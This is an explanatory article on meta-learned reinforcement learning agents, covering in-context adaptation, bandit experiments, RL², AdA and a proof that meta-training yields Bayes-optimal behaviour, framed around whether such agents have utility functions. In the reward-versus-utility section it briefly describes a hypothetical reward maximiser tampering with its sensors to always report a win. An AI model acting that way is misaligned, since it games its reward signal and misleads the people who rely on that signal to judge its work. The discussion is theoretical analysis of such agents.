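# Meta-learned agents and whether they have a utility function

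## What is a meta-learned agent, and what is a utility function?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which developers train a system on many related problems so that it can quickly learn new ones. When the problems require action, the result is a meta-learned agent, typically a neural network that acts, observes what follows, and adapts to unfamiliar environments. In many such agents, developers fix the network's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and the agent then adapts only through changes in its memory. In economics and decision theory, an agent's utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent's choices maximise the expected number. Researchers often say that a trained agent has a utility function. Whether they are right depends partly on how the training works and partly on what it means for an agent to have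 one.

Meta-learning is attractive because the agent can learn quickly once it is deployed. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that must learn where things are kept in somebody's kitchen. Training the robot from scratch in that kitchen would take too long, and its random movements early in training could be dangerous. Meta-learning trains it beforehand on a distribution of kitchens, so that it can learn the layout of a new one from little experience. This requires far more training data, and the robot may adapt poorly to kitchens unlike those in training.

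### Environments, histories and rewards

The same survey describes a toy problem that is easier to reason about. An agent starts at the centre of a circle and does not know where on the circle the goal is. Suppose it earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal and 0 for every other step. The definitions below use this example.

- A *history* is the record of observations and actions so far: $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$.
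- An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation: $e(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. On the circle, each position of the goal makes a different environment.
- A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action: $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$.
- A *reward* is a number that follows each action: $r_t = r_e(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. The subscript is there because different environments may pay for different things.
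- The *return* is the sum of the rewards: $G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.
- A *class of environments* is a set of environments with a shared interface of observations and actions, together with a probability distribution $p(e)$ from which training draws them.

Textbook reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on rewards, usually lets the policy depend only on the current state of the environment. That is enough when the state shows everything relevant. On the circle, the policy must also depend on the history, because the agent's current position doesn't show where the goal is. An agent at the centre should head north if it found the goal there a minute ago, but should search if it has found nothing.

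Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, let each task in a class have its own loss (which the reward determines in reinforcement learning), dynamics and starting conditions. The observation space and task length generally stay the same. On the circle, only the rewarded spot varies.

### Changing the weights and changing the memory

A network of this kind stores information in two places. The weights, $\theta$, fix how it turns inputs into actions. The memory, $m$, is whatever it carries forward from one step to the next: the internal state of a recurrent network, say, or the stretch of past events that a transformer takes in as context. One step of the agent's operation is

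$$(a_t, m_t) = f_\theta(o_t, m_{t-1}).$$

Two copies with identical weights can act quite differently, because their memories differ.

Meta-learning changes the two in separate loops. The outer loop is the training. It draws environments from the class, runs the agent in each, and revises the weights over a great many draws so as to raise the expected return across the class,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\,G \mid \pi_\theta, e\,]\,\big].$$

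The inner loop is the agent's adaptation within a single environment. Suppose an agent has been trained on the circle, its weights $\theta$ are now frozen, and it gets several attempts at one goal. On the first attempt it might walk round the circle until it receives a reward of 1. Its memory now holds the place and the reward, so on the second attempt it goes straight there. Beck and colleagues compare these few attempts with the hundreds of thousands of interactions that a standard algorithm may need to learn one such goal from scratch. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes from the history in memory while the weights stay frozen.

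The distinction between training and deployment is separate from the one between weights and memory. Memory changes in both periods, while frozen weights change only during training. An agent with online learning keeps updating its weights during deployment. Other designs fall in between. In the gradient-based methods that Hoppmann and Scholz describe, the developers hold fixed only the knowledge common to all tasks, and a few steps of ordinary training adjust a set of task-specific parameters for each new task. Memory-based agents don't need those steps. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a DeepMind report, describes them as learners that "behave as if they had a probabilistic model" for exploiting the structure of their tasks. The "as if" leaves open whether they contain such a model, and the same question arises about a utility function.

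The reward has two uses during training. The outer loop uses it to select weights, and in that role it is called the *training reward*. The agent usually receives it too, as part of the next observation. As Beck and colleagues point out, what the environment rewards is one of the things the agent does not know, so it has to see some rewards to find out. The first use ends when training does, but the second may continue if someone keeps measuring the reward and giving it to the agent.

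The developers also decide which rewards count. Beck and colleagues allow for objectives that ignore the rewards from the first few attempts in an environment, which lets an agent take more risks while it explores. The same rewards can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on which attempts the developers count.

### Utility functions

The standard definition goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences and derived the numbers. Their agent compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of lotteries, even if the verdict is indifference. Transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity requires that if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries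 with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ \ge\ \sum_x M(x)\,u(x).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, so the zero point and the unit are conventions, and only the relative sizes of the intervals carry information.

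Some ordinary preferences fail the test. In an example due to Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain \$2,400 to a draw in which 33 tickets in a hundred pay \$2,500, 66 pay \$2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of them also prefer a draw in which 33 tickets in a hundred pay \$2,500 to one in which 34 pay \$2,400, with the rest paying nothing. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option, so this pair of preferences violates independence. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both preferences. An assignment might fit both if the outcomes were described in more detail, because getting nothing after turning down a sure thing could then rank below just getting nothing.

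For an agent that acts over time, the most detailed description of an outcome available from its own experience is the whole history. A utility function over histories assigns a number $u(h)$ to each one, and the agent's task is to choose the policy with the highest $\mathbb{E}[u(h)]$. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines agents this way, with utilities between 0 and 1. Any policy maximises some utility function over histories, so knowing only that an agent maximises one doesn't narrow down its behaviour. If the history includes the rewards, the return is a special case, $u(h) = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$.

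*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same method to extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected return, to a much wider range of utilities. Some utilities have to be excluded because they leave the agent with no optimal policy. For example, suppose that first pressing a button at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and nothing afterwards. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

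### How a reward differs from a utility

A reward is a number that the training process, the agent, or both receive at a particular moment. A utility function is a standard for comparing outcomes, and it applies even if nobody receives anything. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* distinguishes the two by time: a reward reflects the state of a system at one moment, which makes it potentially observable, whereas a utility reflects the agent's ultimate goal and can depend on its full history.

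One can convert a utility into rewards, but the rewards may depend on more than the latest observation and action. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a new piece of experience $x$ after history $h$ as the change in utility it brings, $u(h \cdot x) - u(h)$. For example, a utility on the circle might be 1 for histories with exactly one visit to the goal and 0 for all others. The first visit then gets a reward of $+1$, the second $-1$, and later visits 0. Computing these rewards requires a memory of earlier visits, since the latest observation is the same every time. To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which the utility in this example violates. Roughly, the axiom requires that putting the same experience in front of two histories scales the difference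 in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience.

The distinction also matters for what an agent would do. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define two agents side by side. Write $B$ for an agent's own probabilities, $s$ for the resulting state of the world and $r$ for the reward it observes. One agent picks the action $a$ that maximises expected reward, the other the action that maximises expected utility:

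$$\sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

Suppose a reward maximiser and a utility maximiser both play chess, with 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss. While the sensors work and neither agent can tamper with them, both play to win. If tampering were possible, a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would alter its sensors so that they always report a win. The utility maximiser would have no reason to do this, because its formula does not include the reported number. These are definitions of two idealised agents, and training a network on a reward does not by itself determine which of them, if either, it comes to resemble.

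Papers use the word "reward" in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines reward as a function of history, action and observation that represents the agent's own preferences, and the environment need not supply a designated signal. Reward in this sense is close to a utility.

### Three things "having a utility function" can mean

A thermostat is a simple example of how the meaning of "has a utility function" shifts. It switches a heater on when the living room falls below 20 °C and off when the room is warm enough.

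Suppose the engineers chose among prototypes by a score, deducting a point for every degree the room strayed from 20 °C in each hour of testing. Someone who says the thermostat has a utility function may mean only that its designers specified a reward. That claim is about the engineers and how they tested, so it would be true even of a defective thermostat. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish an agent's own goals from goals that a designer has for a separate agent to pursue.

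A visitor who has never heard of the engineers could watch the room for a week and find that the device acts as if it were maximising $u(h) = -\sum_t |T_t - 20|$, where $T_t$ is the temperature in hour $t$. That is an *ascribed utility*, a function an observer uses to describe or predict behaviour. It requires no reward. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) notes that an observer might attribute purpose even to a system without an explicit reward signal, because its dynamics reveal a preference among possible histories. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system as though it had beliefs and desires.

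The remaining claim is that the agent has a *represented utility*, a component that both encodes the value of outcomes and helps choose actions. A sticker on the thermostat reading "ideal temperature 20 °C" encodes something but doesn't affect the switching. The dial does affect the switching, but it probably doesn't encode the value of outcomes, since the device only compares the present temperature with a threshold. A more elaborate controller that forecast the temperature with the heater on and with it off, scored both forecasts, and acted on the better one would have a represented utility. If the two devices kept the room equally steady, the visitor would ascribe the same utility function to both.

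A change to a device can make one of these claims false without affecting the others. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. The engineers' score and the thermostat's internals are unchanged, but the visitor's formula now predicts badly, and a newcomer who arrived on a cool day might well conclude that the thermostat likes cold.

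Decision theorists have long debated the same gap in humans. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak distinguishes two questions. One is whether preferences define a person's utility function or only reveal it. The other is whether that function corresponds to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. Functionalists hold that utility consists at least partly in its role in preferences but is still real. Much depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains choices, while the "revealed preference" view popular among economists identifies it with the choices or the disposition to make them.

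These questions are harder to answer for the agent on the circle, because nobody designed its internals by hand. We know that its developers specified a reward. When its weights are frozen and it is given goals it has never encountered, does the utility function that best describes its behaviour match that reward, or some other function that only agreed with the reward during training? Does anything in the network encode the value of outcomes and help to choose the agent's actions? If an observer can predict the agent's behaviour well by ascribing a utility function to it, must the network also contain such a component before we can say that the agent has a utility function?

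## How does training across many environments produce an agent that adapts with its weights frozen?

The outer loop trained the agent on the circle to go straight to the goal on its second attempt, without anyone writing that rule into the network. Across many circles, an agent that uses earlier rewards gets a higher return than one that ignores them, so training moves the weights towards values that make the agent use them.

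The technique began with prediction problems. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a series of related problems, and at each step they also gave it the correct answer to the previous step. After enough training, the network's predictions improved within each new problem even when its weights stayed constant. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied the technique to agents. Their networks receive their own last action and the reward that followed it, instead of the correct answer. RL² is so named because it uses reinforcement learning to learn a reinforcement learning algorithm.

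### The training procedure

An *attempt* is one run of an environment from its starting state to its end. A *lifetime* is the whole series of attempts that the agent gets in one environment. (Duan and colleagues call these an "episode" and a "trial", and some later papers use the same two words the other way round.) The procedure is then short:

```
choose initial weights θ
repeat many times:
    draw an environment e from p(e)
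    clear the memory m
    for each of n attempts:
        return e to its starting state, but keep m
        at each step:
            give the network the observation, its last action,
                the last reward and an end-of-attempt flag
            the network outputs an action and an updated m
    G = total reward from all n attempts
    change θ so as to raise the expected G
freeze θ
```

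After the last line, the same inner steps continue in new environments, and only the line that changes θ drops out.

The objective is still $J(\theta)$, the expected return across the class, but the return now covers a whole lifetime. Leaving out discounting,

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of attempt $i$. The simplest way to raise it is the policy gradient. Number the steps of a lifetime consecutively, and let $G_t$ be the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the lifetime. The update is

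$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $b$ is a baseline such as the average return. An action becomes more likely if more reward than usual came after it. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues used more elaborate versions of this rule. Since the action probabilities depend on the memory, and the memory depends on the weights, the update also changes what the network stores. Weights that record where the reward was, for example, make later actions pay better.

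Because $G_t$ runs to the end of the lifetime, an action can get credit for the information it gives the agent. Wang and colleagues tested this on a slot machine with eleven arms and lifetimes of five pulls. One target arm paid 5 and nine others paid 1. The eleventh arm always paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. Pulling it first earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for picking one of the other ten at random, so it looks like a bad choice if only that pull counts. But the remaining four pulls can then earn 5 each, for an average total of 20.55. Searching through the ten arms one at a time averages only 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then stayed with the target.

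The memory has to last from one attempt to the next, or the agent would start every attempt from nothing. Developers clear it between environments because the new environment may reward something else. The agent also needs the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input and kept the others, performance fell to chance on every slot-machine task they tried.

The trained networks earned rewards close to those of algorithms designed by hand for these problems. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's probability of paying 1 uniformly between 0 and 1, trained a network for each setting, and measured its average total reward on 1,000 new machines. They compared the networks with Thompson sampling, which draws a guess about the arms from its current beliefs and acts on that guess, and with the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless series of discounted pulls. Both algorithms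 received the true distribution from which the arms' probabilities were drawn.

| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The shortfall in the last row arose because the outer loop failed to find better weights that existed for the same network. Duan and colleagues showed this by training the same architecture to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. The same pattern appeared in small random environments with ten states and five actions. With 10 attempts per lifetime, RL² earned 156.2 against 150.2 for the best alternative, but with 100 attempts it fell behind, at 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

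### A bandit whose better arm swaps

A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms, is enough to show what the memory contributes. Suppose one arm pays 1, the other pays 0, and the payouts occasionally swap without any signal.

A network with no memory and no inputs, trained while the left arm gives reward, learns to pull left. If the developers freeze its weights and the arms then swap rewards, it keeps pulling left and gets 0 reward every time, because its output depends only on its weights. Further training would eventually teach it to pull right, but it would be wrong again after the next swap.

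Including swaps in the training doesn't help this network. All it can do is pull left with some fixed probability $q$. If each arm is the better one half the time, its expected reward per pull is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $q$ is. The outer loop has nothing to improve.

A recurrent network that receives its last action and reward can do much better. One good rule is to repeat the last action after a 1 and switch arms after a 0. If the arms swap with probability $s$ before each pull, this rule gets an average reward of $1-s$ per pull after the first, or 0.95 when $s$ is 0.05. The network switches arms after a swap because its memory now contains a 0, while its weights stay the same. If the better arm gives a 1 only most of the time, a single 0 is weak evidence, so the network should pull the old arm a few more times before it switches. The right number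 of extra pulls depends on how often the arms swapped in training, and networks trained this way come close to the Bayes-optimal number.

Memory alone doesn't make a network adapt. Suppose the developers train the same recurrent network on a machine whose left arm always gives a reward. Always pulling left earns the maximum, so training never favours weights that respond to a reward of 0. If the arms are then swapped, this network will probably behave like the one without memory, even though the reward is among its inputs. Using the history helps only when there is variation between or within the training environments. This matters for the dispute over whether trained agents pursue reward, since the same reward and update rule can produce a network that adapts or one that doesn't.

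Wang and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one, with frozen weights at test time. The agent chose between two arms that gave rewards with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and $p$ jumped during each lifetime of 100 pulls, often in some lifetimes and rarely in others. The agent had to work out from its rewards which kind of lifetime it was in. It did better than two standard bandit algorithms, one of them Thompson sampling, and better than a simple learning rule from psychology with its best fixed learning rate. When they fitted versions of the psychological rule to the network's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in lifetimes with frequent jumps, so the network had learned to adjust how fast it adapts. This learning rate belongs to the inner loop and is separate from the step size $\alpha$ that the developers chose for the outer loop.

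*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) reports an experiment with literal swaps at random intervals. The policy adapted only when it received the reward as an input. This result supports the need for a reward input, but it isn't a case of in-context adaptation because the network modifies its own weights as it runs.

If the environments vary too little or the agent's lifetime is too short, training can succeed and still produce a fixed habit instead of an agent that adapts. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) shows this for a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives a noisy reward whose average differs between environments. If this average varies little and is usually below 0, the optimal strategy is to ignore the noisy arm without learning anything. The same strategy is optimal if the agent doesn't live long enough to make up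 the reward lost by exploring.

The training environments need to be balanced as well as varied. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which trains language models to act over long periods, analyses a problem with two contexts and two actions. The policy's preference for one action has a part that depends on the context and a part that is the same in both. If the two contexts are about equally common in training, a standard policy-gradient method converges to a policy that uses the context. If one is much more common, training can raise the average reward by strengthening the constant part, and the resulting policy generalises poorly. An agent trained on a swapping bandit whose left arm gave the reward 99 per cent of the time would have much the same problem.

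A visual task by Wang and colleagues shows that the weights don't simply store all the answers. In each trial the agent saw the same two images, randomly placed on the left and right. One image gave a reward of 1 and the other $-1$ throughout the lifetime. At test time the images came from a set of 1,000 that were new to the network. A successfully trained agent always chose the rewarded image from the second trial on, whichever it had picked first. The weights could not have stored which new image was rewarded, but they could store the rule that one image is good and the other bad. Training didn't find this rule reliably. Even with the best settings, only 43 per cent of runs with different random starting points reached maximum performance.

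### Other ways to build an adaptive agent

In RL², the network learns what to store. Other methods specify more of the inner loop, or train it on a different signal.

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the inner loop ordinary training. It learns a set of initial weights $\theta$ and adapts them to each environment $e$ by one or more gradient steps,

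$$\theta_e = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_e(\theta),$$

where $L_e$ is the loss in that environment. The outer loop chooses $\theta$ so that the adapted weights $\theta_e$ perform well. What the agent learns about a new environment is therefore in its weights, and freezing all of them would stop the adaptation. A MAML agent on the swapping bandit would have to collect some pulls, update, and collect more. The outer loop also has to account for the effect of the inner updates, which can be expensive: *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) omits MAML from its bandit comparisons with 500 and 1,000 pulls because training it cost too much.

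VariBAD, which Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the weights frozen but trains the memory specifically to describe the environment. One network takes the history as input and outputs the mean and variance of a small set of numbers that describe the environment. A second network chooses actions based on the current observation and this output. During training, a third network is trained to predict observations and rewards from samples of the description, which encourages the description to contain whatever distinguishes one environment from another. On the circle, it would come to encode where the goal might be and how uncertain that is. Researchers therefore know where to find the agent's beliefs about the environment, whereas in an RL² agent they have to search the memory for them.

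Algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer both use imitation learning for the outer loop. In algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developers first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and record everything it does as it learns. They then train a transformer to predict the next action in these records. If its context covers many attempts, the transformer must reproduce the improvement from one attempt to the next to predict well. Its weights therefore store a way of improving, which the agent applies to its own earlier attempts in the context.

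Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced the decision-pretrained transformer in 2023. It learns to predict the action an expert would take, given a new observation and a collection of past interactions with the same environment. The interactions needn't be in order or come from a good policy. To predict the expert's action, the transformer has to infer from them which environment it is in. When several environments remain possible, it samples each action in proportion to how likely the expert is to choose it, which resembles Thompson sampling.

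*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement pretraining from supervised pretraining, which affects what "training reward" can mean. In RL², the outer loop selects weights by the reward. In algorithm distillation, it selects them by how well they predict recorded actions, and the reward matters only because the recorded algorithm was optimizing for it and because it appears in the context. A perfect imitator of an algorithm that was bad at earning reward will therefore also be bad at it.

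With frozen weights, as *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out, any learning has to happen as the network runs on its context. *Convergence and Emergence* constructs an example. A standard way to learn how much reward to expect from a state $s$ is the temporal-difference update,

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)\,],$$

which moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state $s'$. The paper specifies weights for a simplified transformer such that each step of its intermediate output carries out this update on the data in the context. It also proves that these weights are a global minimum of one particular training loss. That shows that a frozen network can run a learning algorithm and that a training objective can favour it. Whether a large network trained on something else does the same is a matter for experiment.

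### How far the adaptation carries

Even the early bandit agents adapted well only to some new machines. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on machines whose two arms were linked, so that one paid with probability $p$ and the other with $1-p$, and others on machines with independent arms. Agents trained on linked arms did well on other linked machines, including some with values of $p$ they had not seen in training. On independent arms, they did worse than agents trained there, because they had learned that a bad left arm means a good right one and could not drop that assumption.

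DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), applies the RL² scheme to a much wider class of tasks. Its simulated three-dimensional world has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent sees this world through a first-person camera and earns reward only while a stated goal holds. Each task has rules about what happens when certain objects meet. For example, both may vanish and others appear. The developers hid some of these rules from the agent. Attempts lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and each training lifetime had one to six attempts. The single-agent version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

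With its weights frozen, AdA improved over successive attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. It continued to improve when given 13 attempts, more than twice the maximum in training. On 30 tasks written by hand, its scores rose about as quickly as those of human players, although the players reported lag that may have hindered them. In one task, the agent tried different combinations of objects until it found the one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently. It failed when the solution was very unlike its training. For example, humans could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in the training world.

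DeepMind also varied the network and the training tasks. An ordinary recurrent network of the same size hardly adapted, but adding attention, which lets a network look up particular past moments, recovered most of the transformer's performance. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than drawing them uniformly, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks led to better performance on new tasks than training on a pool of 200 million. These comparisons mostly used a single training run each, but they fit the bandit argument that the outer loop produces an adaptive agent when the network can store the history and using that history earns more reward.

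However, AdA's inputs include a description of its goal, so it mostly has to learn how to achieve that goal, whereas the agent on the circle has to discover what earns reward. AdA's success is therefore strong evidence that frozen networks can learn how a new environment works, but weaker evidence that they can learn what to aim for from rewards alone.

More recent work has tried to cover many kinds of environment with one network. *Vintix* (2025) scaled algorithm distillation to several domains, and its agent corrected itself on training tasks and adapted to some variations in their parameters. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to a decision-pretrained transformer with 928 million parameters. They trained it on about 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, building climate control and simulated driving, and held out 46 more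 tasks for testing. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 per cent and the expert whose actions the model learned to predict scores 100.

With 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in its context, the model scored 102 per cent on the new driving tasks, 100 and 92 per cent in two control domains, and 78 per cent on managing energy in buildings. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well when it started with an empty context and relied on its own experience. In the other two, which involve manipulating objects with robot arms and hands, it did clearly worse without demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that its ability to explore remains limited. The model also cannot move to an entirely new domain, because it has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks with its own format of observations and actions.

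A model that starts with an empty context can also score high without adapting. In four domains the model came close to expert performance on its first attempt at the training tasks, which left little to learn from the context. Improvement over later attempts is better evidence of adaptation, and the model did improve on the training tasks in most domains. Polubarov and colleagues also found that the model's choices of action narrowed as its context grew from nothing to 500 steps of expert demonstrations. This could mean that the model was ruling out possible environments, but its choices would also narrow if it were only copying the expert.

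The same doubt applies to language models, which can adapt in context without special training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared changing the context with updating the weights on four benchmarks. Changing the context gave the largest gain of any single method, and combining the two did best. It is less clear what the models do with the rewards in their context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies frozen language models that receive the raw record of their past attempts, each with its reward, and concludes that this process is closer to ordinary learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. The swapping bandit suggests a way to tell these apart. After many rewarded pulls on the left and then a few unrewarded ones, a model that copies the most common action in its context will pull left again, while a model that uses the rewards will try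 the right.

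## Why does a meta-trained agent act like a Bayesian maximiser of its training reward?

On the swapping bandit, one can use Bayes's rule to work out how many unrewarded pulls an agent should accept before trying the other arm. The outer loop never does this calculation, but if it maximises the average return, the network ends up making the choices that the calculation would give. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* gives a short argument for why this happens.

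### The average over environments is itself an environment

Suppose the agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so that the return $G(h)$ depends only on the complete history $h$. Suppose also that every environment starts with the same observation. In environment $e$, a policy $\pi$ then produces the history $h$ with probability

$$P(h \mid \pi, e) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; e(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

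The factors $\pi$ come from the agent and the factors $e$ from the environment. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so its own factors are the same for every $e$. When we average over the class, we can move them outside the sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_e p(e) \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, e)\, G(h) = \sum_h G(h) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; \underbrace{\sum_e p(e) \prod_{t} e(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\xi(h)}.$$

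The right-hand side is the expected return in one environment, the mixture $\xi$. Training on many circles is therefore mathematically the same as training on a single environment where the circle is selected at the start and the agent isn't told which one it is.

The mixture sounds like a fixed average, but its predictions adapt. To get the probability of the next observation, divide $\xi$ for the longer history by $\xi$ for the shorter one:

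$$\xi(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_e p(e \mid h_t)\, e(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad p(e \mid h_t) = \frac{p(e)\prod_{k<t} e(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k)}{\sum_{e'} p(e')\prod_{k<t} e'(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k)}.$$

Bayes's rule gives the weights $p(e \mid h_t)$ when $p$ is the prior. On the circle, every goal position starts out equally likely, and once the agent has walked the northern half without a reward, only positions in the southern half keep any weight. Given the history, the posterior does not depend on the policy, because the agent chooses its actions without knowing $e$. Its decision to walk north is therefore no evidence that the goal is there, and only what it then observes can change the weights.

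The best policy in the mixture follows by working backwards from the last step:

$$Q(h_t, a_t) = \sum_{o_{t+1}} \xi(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h_{t+1}, a')\,\big],$$

with $Q = 0$ after the end. A policy that always takes an action with the highest $Q$ achieves the highest expected return given the prior $p$, which is what "Bayes-optimal" means. Since $J$ is the expected return in the mixture, a policy that fully maximises the meta-training objective is Bayes-optimal with $p$ as its prior. It also explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, because $Q(h_{t+1}, a')$ already includes whatever the agent can earn later from what it finds out now.

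An observer who knew $p$ and the reward could therefore predict such an agent's choices, apart from ties, by ascribing to it the utility function $u(h) = G(h)$ and the beliefs $p(e \mid h_t)$. The prediction covers only histories that can occur in training, because histories with probability 0 add nothing to $J$ and the agent can do anything in them without losing return.

The agent would also be risk-neutral in reward, so it would give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for a 51 per cent chance of 2. Developers who want more caution can change the objective or, as *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* suggests, sample training environments according to how well the agent is doing.

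### Inference by curve fitting

The network's outputs agree with a Bayesian posterior even though nothing in the training procedure computes one. Prediction is the simplest case. Suppose each training run uses a coin with an unknown bias, all biases are equally likely, and the network has to give a probability for each toss. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

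Take all the training runs that began with three heads. Coins that favour heads are over-represented among them, because such coins produce that beginning more often. As a result, the fourth toss is heads in four fifths of these runs. A network that simply fits this frequency will output 0.8 after three heads. Bayes's rule gives the same answer, since the probability of heads after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$. The same holds for every other history. The expected loss is

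$$-\sum_x \xi(x) \log \pi(x),$$

where $x$ is a whole sequence of tosses, and it is lowest when the network's probabilities $\pi$ equal those of the mixture. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* calls the training data "Bayes-filtered" for this reason. The sampling has already done the work of Bayes's rule, and the network only has to fit a curve to the results.

This is *amortised* inference. The developers train the network once, over a very large number of training runs, and afterwards it produces each answer in a single pass through its weights. Exact Bayesian inference needs a new calculation at every step, and for most interesting classes the sums are too large to compute.

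The prior also limits how much worse the mixture can do than a predictor that knew the environment $e$ from the start. The sum $\xi(x)$ includes the term $p(e)\,e(x)$, so it is never smaller than that term. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the mixture's total extra loss is at most $\log(1/p(e))$. For an environment with a prior probability of one in a million, the extra loss is at most about 20 bits, however long the sequence. If $p(e)$ is 0, this gives no bound.

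Acting is harder to learn than predicting because the histories an agent sees depend on its policy, whereas the coin tosses don't depend on the network's output. The optimal policy is also unknown, so training has to improve the policy and learn its consequences at the same time. In the DeepMind report's method, the network outputs an estimate $q_t(a)$ of the return from each action, and training reduces the squared difference between $q_t(a_t)$ and $r_t + q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})$. The agent chooses actions at random at first, then increasingly favours those with the highest estimates. The policy gradient is another way to reach the same optimum.

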